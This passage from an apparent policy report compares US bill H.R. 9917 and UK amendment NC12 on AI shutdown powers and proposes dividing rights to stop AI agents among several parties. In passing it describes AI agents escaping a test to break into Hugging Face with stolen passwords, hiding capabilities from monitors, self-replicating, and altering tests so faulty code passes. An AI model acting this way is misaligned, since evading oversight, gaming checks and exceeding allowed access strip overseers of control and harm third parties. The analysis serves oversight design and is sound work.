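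However, the bill excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a reporting system that loses a form, but much less so for a shutdown mechanism that fails in an emergency, because a technical defect is the most likely reason for such a failure.

### When the government could step in

The department could issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

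- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

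The fourth kind is very broad. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes it as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the main definition doesn't require any risk. The definition includes examples, such as a system that subverts its monitoring or gets hold of its own model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it isn't limited to them. A coding agent that alters a test so that its faulty program passes is also pursuing a goal that nobody intended. If such behaviour counts, the department could probably find a covered incident involving almost any major model.

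The bill would not let Homeland Security act on a serious danger before an incident happened. Researchers showed in June that Fable 5 could help people hack, but by Anthropic's account the model had not pursued a goal of its own, hidden anything or caused a disaster. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic, and presents the bill as a response to that episode as well as to July's. On these facts, Homeland Security could not have intervened in June under the bill, and the Commerce Department would still have needed its export law.

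A better rule would require actual or threatened harm in both situations. The department could then act before a disaster, but not merely because a test had been altered.

### What an order would involve

An order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, tell users about it where possible, and confirm to the department that it had complied. The department would then verify this, by inspecting the company's premises if necessary, and report to Congress.

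The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and its records of what the model had done. Unlike smashing a robot, this would let investigators study what went wrong and let the company restart the model if the order turned out to be a mistake.

A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The department would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. The bill doesn't specify when an order expires or whether the court may suspend it while considering the case, though federal appeals courts generally can.

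A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue condition, the maximum is about 15 times its daily revenue from the technology. A company that earned $100 million a day from its models would lose less by paying the fine than by shutting them all down. The fine alone might not make such a company comply, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to order it to.

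### Would it have covered July 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this exclusion and adds that the test used an unreleased model.

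The Department of Homeland Security could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the open internet. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which hardly describes another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing" and doesn't require that testing to be controlled. The department has the better argument, because the exclusion lets companies provoke bad behaviour safely, and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment.

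A bigger problem is that the bill may not cover unreleased models, because it defines a covered company by the technology it makes available to others. According to Roll Call, the agents ran on a combination of a GPT model and an unreleased model. The department might have been able to order OpenAI to stop the GPT model, but its power over the unreleased one would have been doubtful. This gap is serious because a company's newest and most capable model is at first used only inside the company, where staff may test it with some safeguards turned off.

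Even if the bill clearly applied, its reporting deadline would have been an obstacle. Covered companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI identified the attackers as its own agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August, six days after it stopped the last version it found. The department could have counted from the alert on 27 June instead, making the report due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. But in June the agents were still probing OpenAI's internal network, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

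California requires large AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and within 15 days otherwise. A federal shutdown power would need a reporting deadline of hours for any ongoing incident, whether or not it puts lives at risk.

### Hosts and published models

Under the bill, an order goes to "the covered entity at issue". A cloud company might qualify if it earns enough from selling access to a covered model, but probably not if it only rents out computers. If an AI agent had copied itself onto a rented server, the department could therefore order the developer to act but not the server's owner. The department could ask the owner to help, or the FBI could seek a warrant.

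The bill would do even less about models that anyone can download, because an order to the developer wouldn't stop the downloaded copies. The bill may not cover a company that only publishes weights, because the company doesn't offer a hosted service or anything similar.

The bill would require a company that publishes a model and also sells access to it to be able to shut down a technology it only partly controls. The department could decide that the duty covers only the company's own computers, which would leave downloaded copies running. Or it could decide that covered companies may not publish their models. That would be a major change to the AI industry, and if Congress wants it, Congress should make it openly. The bill only tells the department to consider how companies release their model weights when it updates the definitions.

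In practice, the department also could not enforce an order against some developers, such as the one that made the Chinese model Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack.

### Alex Sobel's amendment

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would create a power to shut down data centres as well as AI systems. By 3 June, eleven other MPs supported it, including Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent.

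NC12 would have let the government make regulations giving "last-resort powers" to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, but would not have created those powers itself. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that the use or operation of an AI system had contributed to this, and that the result posed a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

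| | H.R. 9917 | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of State, once regulations grant the power |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened, even a minor one | A compromised network that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Reach | A covered company's AI systems | AI systems and whole data centres |
| Report to legislators | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate if possible |
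| Challenge | The department, then a federal appeals court | The High Court, but expressly only for enforcement measures |

NC12's trigger is better because it sets a high threshold and allows the minister to act before the worst harm happens. It also expressly covers AI systems that don't act autonomously, so it would apply if criminals used a model under their control to attack the electricity grid.

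Its requirements for preparation are also better. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. H.R. 9917 doesn't expressly require any emergency exercises, and an untested shutdown mechanism may well fail when someone needs it.

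But NC12 has the same gap as the American bill for unreleased models. It covers AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so a model that escaped during internal testing would not clearly qualify. A British minister also couldn't shut down a data centre in Texas.

NC12's provision for court relief is oddly narrow. If the minister turned off a data centre because its operator had broken the regulations, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measure and order compensation. NC12 gives no such express right to an operator that obeys a shutdown direction straight away. That operator could seek ordinary judicial review, but would find it harder to get compensation for its losses than one that had resisted.

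### What Parliament did with it

The Commons debated NC12 with many other amendments on 16 June 2026. MPs voted on only three, and NC12 was not one of them, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They rejected all three and passed the bill, so NC12 fell without a decision.

Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported in early September that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The Cabinet Office rejected the proposal on 11 September, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Peers continued to pursue a shutdown clause, but the Cabinet Office's opposition made it unlikely to become law.

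The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as a broad power to inspect AI companies and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The power could apply to a foreign developer whose model a British energy company uses. Inspection might help the government find a dangerous model, but would not itself shut the model down.

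The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Even without NC12, the bill would let British ministers give directions to regulated organisations, which will include data centres, in the interests of national security. This might include ordering them to disconnect an AI system. Some of these directions may be secret. In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether somebody in Parliament could scrutinise even the redacted ones, and the minister said yes, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

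In a grave emergency, ministers could also use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary regulations on almost anything, including the confiscation or destruction of property. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Ministers could probably use these powers to shut down a data centre, but no engineer would have rehearsed the shutdown, and ministers did not use the powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

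### Does a national switch help?

The British government's main objection to a kill switch is that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that a switch would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reproduces both comments from a BBC report.

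This objection is good if a foreign model attacks Britain from foreign computers, but weak if the danger comes through British systems. Suppose hospitals across the country use the same AI model to set drug doses, and an update makes it set them ten times too high. Blocking the model in Britain would protect British patients even if it kept running everywhere else. A British order would also work against an agent running in a London data centre.

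The objection applies less to the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. Supporters of H.R. 9917 argue that no current law ensures these companies can stop their own systems. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a shutdown capability. Polls don't show whether a power would work, and the question probably didn't mention the 48-hour window or the testing exclusion. But OpenAI's decision to restart its tests shortly before the July attack gave supporters a strong argument, because someone without a deadline for the next model might have decided differently.

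Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also says that good brakes let cars go fast. Customers may well trust a system more if its developer can stop it, which is a reason to require companies to have a shutdown mechanism. Letting the government use that mechanism needs a separate justification, such as a company's reluctance to lose money or an intelligence agency's knowledge of a threat that the company can't see.

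### Shutting down something people need

Even a justified shutdown can hurt people who rely on other services in the same data centre. In the Commons debate, Sobel quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation", which is a reason both to protect them and to avoid switching them off. A single data centre may run an AI agent, a bank's payments and a hospital's patient records, and NC12 would have let a minister shut down all three to stop the agent.

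H.R. 9917 is more precise because it is about AI systems and allows partial measures. It also requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but only when writing the general rules. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't expressly require the department to consider the effects of the shutdown itself. Disabling a dangerous product can cut people off from help, which is why Verizon objected to Samsung's phone update. Congress should require the department to consider this risk before each order, unless there is no time.

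The June export order also shows how a narrow restriction can become a broad one. If a company can suspend one account, disable one capability or block one country, a government has more reason to use a mild measure. H.R. 9917's requirement to build such tools may therefore be more valuable than the shutdown power.

Strong state powers may also lead companies to avoid a country. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures don't separate the effect of shutdown powers from that of regulation in general. A company is unlikely to give up the British market over a power that ministers may never use, but it might delay a release if it had to install special equipment first.

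### Political misuse

Charles (2026) objects in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that H.R. 9917 would let the government shut down AI technology "on a whim". This is an overstatement, since the department would have to find a covered incident, consult other officials, act proportionately and defend its order in court. But the objection has some merit because the definition of a loss-of-control scenario is broad.

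Suppose an administration dislikes what a popular chatbot tells people about the president. It discovers that a coding agent running on the same model has altered a test, and on the Thursday before a Tuesday election it orders the company to suspend the model. The order is plainly disproportionate, but it takes effect immediately. The department might not answer a request for reconsideration until polling day, so only a quick ruling from the appeals court would help.

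An order could also require a company to suspend individual users' accounts that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. There has to be a covered incident first, but the bill doesn't expressly require the account to be connected to it. A court would probably read that limit into the proportionality requirement, but it would be better for Congress to state it in the bill.

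American courts would scrutinize an order aimed at what a chatbot says more closely than one aimed at hacking, though they may still defer to the government on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that barred TikTok from the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. President Trump then repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the statute, so TikTok could operate only as long as he allowed it. A company facing a possible AI shutdown order might have the same reason to please the administration, even if no order ever came.

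The risk of misuse is a reason to limit the power rather than reject it, because governments can already improvise with laws that offer fewer protections, as the export order showed. An order should expire after a week or two unless a judge extends it. This would hardly hinder the government in a real emergency, since it should by then have evidence to show the judge, but it would make a politically motivated shutdown much harder to sustain.

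### Whether Congress will pass the bill

In late November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. He may then have more influence, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post in the House, on 18 November.

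Another bill, the FRONTIER Act from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, could affect how governments learn about incidents. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version, which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do. Broadband Breakfast reports that the text of that version has not been released.

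## Dividing shutdown rights over AI agents among several parties

Suppose a travel agency's booking agent is flooding a small hotel's reservation system at two in the morning. A government order would come too late. The hotel can block the agent from its own system, but the travel agency's staff are asleep, and neither the agency's cloud company nor the model's developer has a clear duty to help. Perez surveyed forty AI governance documents, from statutes to company policies, and found binding rules on stopping AI systems in only seven. None provides for stopping a system at several places at once.

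A law that shared out the power to stop agents could give each party one or more of these rights:

- **Block locally.** Refuse the agent access to one's own systems, as the hotel already can.
- **Demand a pause.** Require somebody else to halt the agent briefly or explain why not.
- **Stop the agent directly.** Cut off its server, its passwords or the model it relies on.
- **Order others to stop it.** Compel companies to act under threat of a penalty.

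It makes sense for more parties to hold the milder shutdown rights than the stronger ones, because mistakes with the stronger rights can do more harm. A hotel that blocks a harmless agent by mistake loses a few bookings, while a regulator that orders a cloud company to close the wrong server could disable a hospital.

### What the published proposals would do

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) starts from the law on human agents, which lets the person who appointed an agent end the relationship by withdrawing its authority. Kolt doubts this will work well for AI agents, because stopping one may cause heavy losses and a capable agent may resist. The power also belongs only to the person the agent works for, so a third party such as a hotel cannot use it.

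Duties to stop an agent could follow Kolt's test for liability, which is based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. This test is more useful than one based on who had control, because companies could escape a control-based test by giving up control. For example, a firm that never installed a stop button would be better off than one that pressed its button too late.

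Contracts can fill some gaps. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal kill switch", a contract term that lets a user withdraw an agent's authority in real time. Where a full stop would be too costly, the contract would narrow what the agent may do, with remedies and notice periods agreed in advance. A travel agency could use the term to stop its agent from making new bookings while still letting it answer questions. But the hotel has no contract with the agent's developer, so it could not invoke the term.

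An AI agent can be halted at the model, its connections to other services, the server running its program, the servers running the model, the processors or the power supply. Different companies often control these places. Perez would require each company by law to keep a working means of stopping the agent and to use it when ordered. The companies would all have to agree on a plan before anyone deployed the agent.

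Perez would also let a government agency send emergency orders to cloud companies and other infrastructure providers, whereas H.R. 9917 mainly concerns companies that operate AI models. Each order would have to give reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and specify the conditions for restarting.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also focuses on infrastructure. Its emergency goal is containment, so responders would not have to delete every copy of a runaway system immediately, as long as no copy could operate freely. Containment is a sensible goal for a shutdown law too, because investigators may need a surviving copy to find out what went wrong.

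In evidence to the British Parliament, PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, proposed that operators of essential services should have to be able to disable an AI system whenever they think it dangerous or a regulator tells them to, and to keep a basic service running without it. They would also have to test both abilities regularly. People can support this proposal without supporting a wider pause.

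### Identifying the agent

The hotel can't demand a pause unless it knows whose agent to complain about. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier so that an investigator knows whom to pursue after an incident.

An identifier for the model alone would cover too many agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents built from the same release share a model hash, a digital fingerprint of the model. If the developer cut off every agent with the booking agent's hash, it would also cut off thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong.

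In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe how an identifier could link an agent to the agents it creates to do parts of its work, and to a legally responsible person or company. A trusted intermediary might keep that person's or company's name confidential until somebody had a good reason to ask for it. A website could also give agents a separate entrance, called an agent channel, and close it during an attack. A hotel, for example, could close its agent channel while human guests kept booking.

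These tools have weaknesses. Attackers could steal identifiers or use them to pick valuable targets. Few agents might use the separate entrance, and no intermediary can monitor an agent run on a home computer. Certificates of good behaviour may also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

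Agent identifiers will help most with accidents, since someone planning an attack will avoid them or use a false one. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen passwords, and would have been unlikely to identify themselves. Like a robot's markings, an identifier mainly helps an honest owner show that a machine is harmless. A website should be free to turn away an agent without one, but a missing identifier alone should not justify shutting the agent down everywhere.

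### What the rules for physical machines suggest

The broad privilege to use force against a robot that is crushing a pedestrian works because anyone nearby can see what is happening. A computer attack is harder to trace, so the emergency right to act against software should be widely available but allow only blocking the software and demanding a pause.

The passenger alarm on British trains is a good model for a demand to pause an agent. Perez explains that on current carriages, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. Similarly, a demand to pause an agent could take effect automatically if the deployer has declared in advance that pausing is safe, as it should be for a booking agent. For an agent that controls a hospital's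 drug pumps, the demand would go to a person on duty.

A deployer should have a deadline for answering a demand to pause its AI agent, as robotaxi companies in California do. People who get no answer may try something more dangerous, such as hacking back. Passengers took a similar risk at Holland Park in 2013, when smoke filled a London Underground carriage. They pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

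American officers need special training before they may jam a drone, and a similar requirement would suit software. Like jamming, shutting down a shared server can harm uninvolved people, so anyone with that power should have to train for it and prove their identity, but a hotel clerk should not need training or permission to block an agent. Similarly, under California's refinery rules, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

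The rule that people should try milder methods first is harder to apply to AI agents than to robots. Tipping over a robot usually stops it, but an agent that loses one tool may switch to another, so a mild measure could warn a hostile agent without stopping it. People should start by narrowing the agent's permissions if they suspect an accident, but go straight to a full pause if they see it evading controls.

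Even a complete stop can be dangerous. In July 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked train's locomotive and shut off its engine, as the railway's instructions directed. That left no engine running to maintain the air brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. A halted agent can likewise leave behind a half-finished database change or an order that another system will still carry out, so a shutdown plan should specify how to leave everything safe.

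Prompt reporting works for dogs and drones, and it should work for AI agents. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the developer before the authorities. Perez would have deployers report to both at once, which is better because the developer has an interest in playing the incident down. Regulators will need a way to filter the reports, since agents can write convincing false ones in large numbers.

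The rule for who pays for mistakes is the easiest to borrow. A deployer should bear the cost of a short pause that someone reasonably demanded, just as a robot's owner bears the cost of a reasonable rescue. Anyone who makes a baseless demand should pay for any losses it causes. If a government mistakenly orders a long shutdown, it should compensate the company, because the company had to comply.

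### Where software differs

Unlike a destroyed robot, a deleted AI agent may still be running as a copy elsewhere. PauseAI UK cites tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in which models' success rate at self-replication tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. An order to shut down one server may therefore achieve little. A better order would describe the activity to be stopped and require every company that finds it to check for copies.

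Software can also act too quickly for a committee to meet and stop it. An agent might make hundreds of bookings an hour, or trade shares even faster. Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless somebody regularly renews their authorisation. Victorian railways had a similar rule. A driver who ran over a small explosive warning charge had to stop, proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. With automatic expiry, however, a fault in the renewal system could stop thousands of harmless agents at once.

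National borders are a bigger obstacle to shutting down an agent with servers in three countries than a robot on a pavement. Antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain Conficker, a malicious program that began spreading around the world in 2008, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Contracts could help, because an international cloud company can make every customer accept the same emergency rules, but they won't bind a host that wants the attack to continue.

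Many more people may depend on one piece of software than on one delivery robot. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks, though no AI was involved. PauseAI UK warns that an operator with no backup may keep a dangerous system running because switching it off would cause an immediate blackout. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI shutdown, such as triaging patients or authorising payments.

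A software stop can often be undone. A host can pause an agent, save its state and restart it an hour later, whereas nobody can undo a drone crash. A mistaken pause therefore does less harm than mistakenly bringing down a drone, which is a good reason to let more people request a pause.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Chan and colleagues discuss "rollbacks", which reverse an agent's actions, but warn that developers may supervise agents less carefully if somebody else will clean up. Perez suggests delaying the final effect of certain risky actions, for example by holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. The delay gives somebody time to intervene, but would be unsuitable where speed matters more, as with an urgent hospital order.

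### How many parties should have to agree?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five parties can each stop an agent acting alone. Each misses a real emergency 20% of the time and raises a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when nothing is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss an emergency is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, but the chance that at least one raises a false alarm when nothing is wrong is about 4.9%.

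In the last two columns of the table, the parties' errors are no longer independent, because all five parties watch the same data feed from the developer. In 10% of emergencies the feed shows nothing unusual, so everyone misses the problem. On 0.5% of normal occasions it shows a problem that doesn't exist, and everyone believes it. Each party's individual error rates are unchanged.

| Rule | Missed emergencies (independent) | False stops (independent) | Missed emergencies (shared feed) | False stops (shared feed) |
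|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can stop the agent | 0.03% | 4.9% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Two must agree | 0.7% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.5% |
| Three must agree | 5.8% | 0.001% | 11.0% | 0.5% |

If the parties make mistakes independently, the number who must agree to stop an agent greatly affects how many false stops and missed emergencies there are. Suppose the agent does something suspicious 10,000 times a year and ten of those are real emergencies. If any one party can stop it, there will be about 490 false stops a year and almost no missed emergencies. If two must agree, there will be about ten false stops a year and one missed emergency every 15 years. If three must agree, there will be about one false stop a decade and one missed emergency roughly every two years.

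The best rule depends on how much harm each mistake does. On these numbers, letting one party act alone is better than requiring two only if a missed emergency is worse than about 7,500 false stops. That may be true if a false stop pauses a booking agent for five minutes, but it is unlikely if each one shuts down a bank's payments. A sensible law could therefore let one party trigger a short pause but require a second party's agreement to extend it.

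When all five parties watch the same feed, the rule for stopping the agent hardly affects how many emergencies they miss. If any one party can stop the agent, the five miss about 300 times as many emergencies as before, because they all have the same blind spot. Adding a sixth party who watches the same feed would barely help, but replacing one of the five with someone who has separate information would help much more.

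Affected parties are valuable because an agent that can tamper with its developer's monitoring may be unable to tamper with theirs. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion from its own records, without any data from OpenAI.

Sharing information can still be useful, because the hotel and the cloud company may each hold part of the evidence. But sharing conclusions too early is dangerous, because if the developer announces that an alert is false, the others may stop investigating. Each party should record its own view before exchanging evidence.

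### The case against spreading the power widely

Rivals could abuse a right to demand pauses. A competing travel agency might complain about the booking agent every Friday in the holiday season. Railways have long had this problem with passenger alarms. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delays. Railways keep the alarms and fine people who misuse them. A similar law for agents could require each demand to include a verified name and some evidence, and withdraw the right from people who repeatedly misuse it.

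Extortion is a more serious worry, because a host that can suspend an agent during a company's busiest week could demand money not to do so. But the host already has physical control of the server, so a carefully limited legal right would add little to its power. The law should forbid anyone from selling a promise not to use a shutdown right, and from pausing an agent repeatedly on the same evidence.

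Outsiders might also steal the means of stopping an agent. Perez describes a stranger who changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and got the agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. Every new remote stop button gives attackers another target, which is a good argument against giving one to every affected party. But a right to demand a pause needs only a monitored phone line or inbox. The system that checks who is giving a command should be separate from the agent.

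When many people can act, each may leave it to somebody else, as happened at the Massachusetts escalator. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Clear instructions probably help, though one rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked. For AI agents, the law should name one party that must act first and another that must act if the first doesn't.

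### The case against concentrating it

The developer usually understands the model best, can stop it in the right order and, if it alone holds the shutdown power, can't blame anyone else for a delay. These are good reasons for the developer or deployer to act first, but they don't justify giving either of them sole power to shut it down.

One party may respond slowly to a warning, as OpenAI did on 19 July, or misunderstand it. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, several alarms reached the control room, but the staff wrongly blamed a familiar fault in the pipes, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

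The company in charge may also hesitate to shut an agent down because doing so would lose revenue or delay research. A government agency has different incentives, but it can hesitate too. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, European regulators followed on 12 March, and the United States acted on 13 March. If the American regulator had been the only one able to ground the aircraft, passengers elsewhere would have kept flying on it for longer.

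A supporter of central control could object that several regulators might issue conflicting orders, such as one telling a company to delete an agent and another telling it to preserve the evidence. The simplest solution is for every emergency order to start by pausing the agent and preserving its records, and to leave deletion for a court or a later decision.

### A possible division

The table suggests one way to share the rights. No country has adopted it.

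| Party | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Stop its own agent | Must keep a basic service for people who depend on it |
| Developer | Stop supplying the model to that agent | May cut off other customers only if the model itself is at fault |
| Host | Suspend the agent's server if the deployer doesn't answer | One hour, unless the deployer agrees or a regulator extends it |
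| Affected party | Block the agent locally and demand a pause | Must give a name and evidence, and pay for baseless demands |
| Government | Order any of these companies to stop the agent | Written reasons, an expiry date and quick review by a court |

At two in the morning, the hotel would block the booking agent and use the agent's identifier to send a demand to the travel agency. If nobody answered within ten minutes, the demand would go to the cloud company, which would suspend the server for an hour and save the agent's state. The law would protect the cloud company from a breach-of-contract claim if it acted reasonably, because without that protection it might choose not to act.

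The travel agency could restart the agent once it had fixed the problem. After a serious incident, an independent party should first confirm that the repair works, as American regulators did before each 737 MAX could fly again. The agency would lose an hour of night-time bookings if the hotel had shut the agent down by reasonable mistake, but a correct shutdown would spare other hotels the same flood of reservations.
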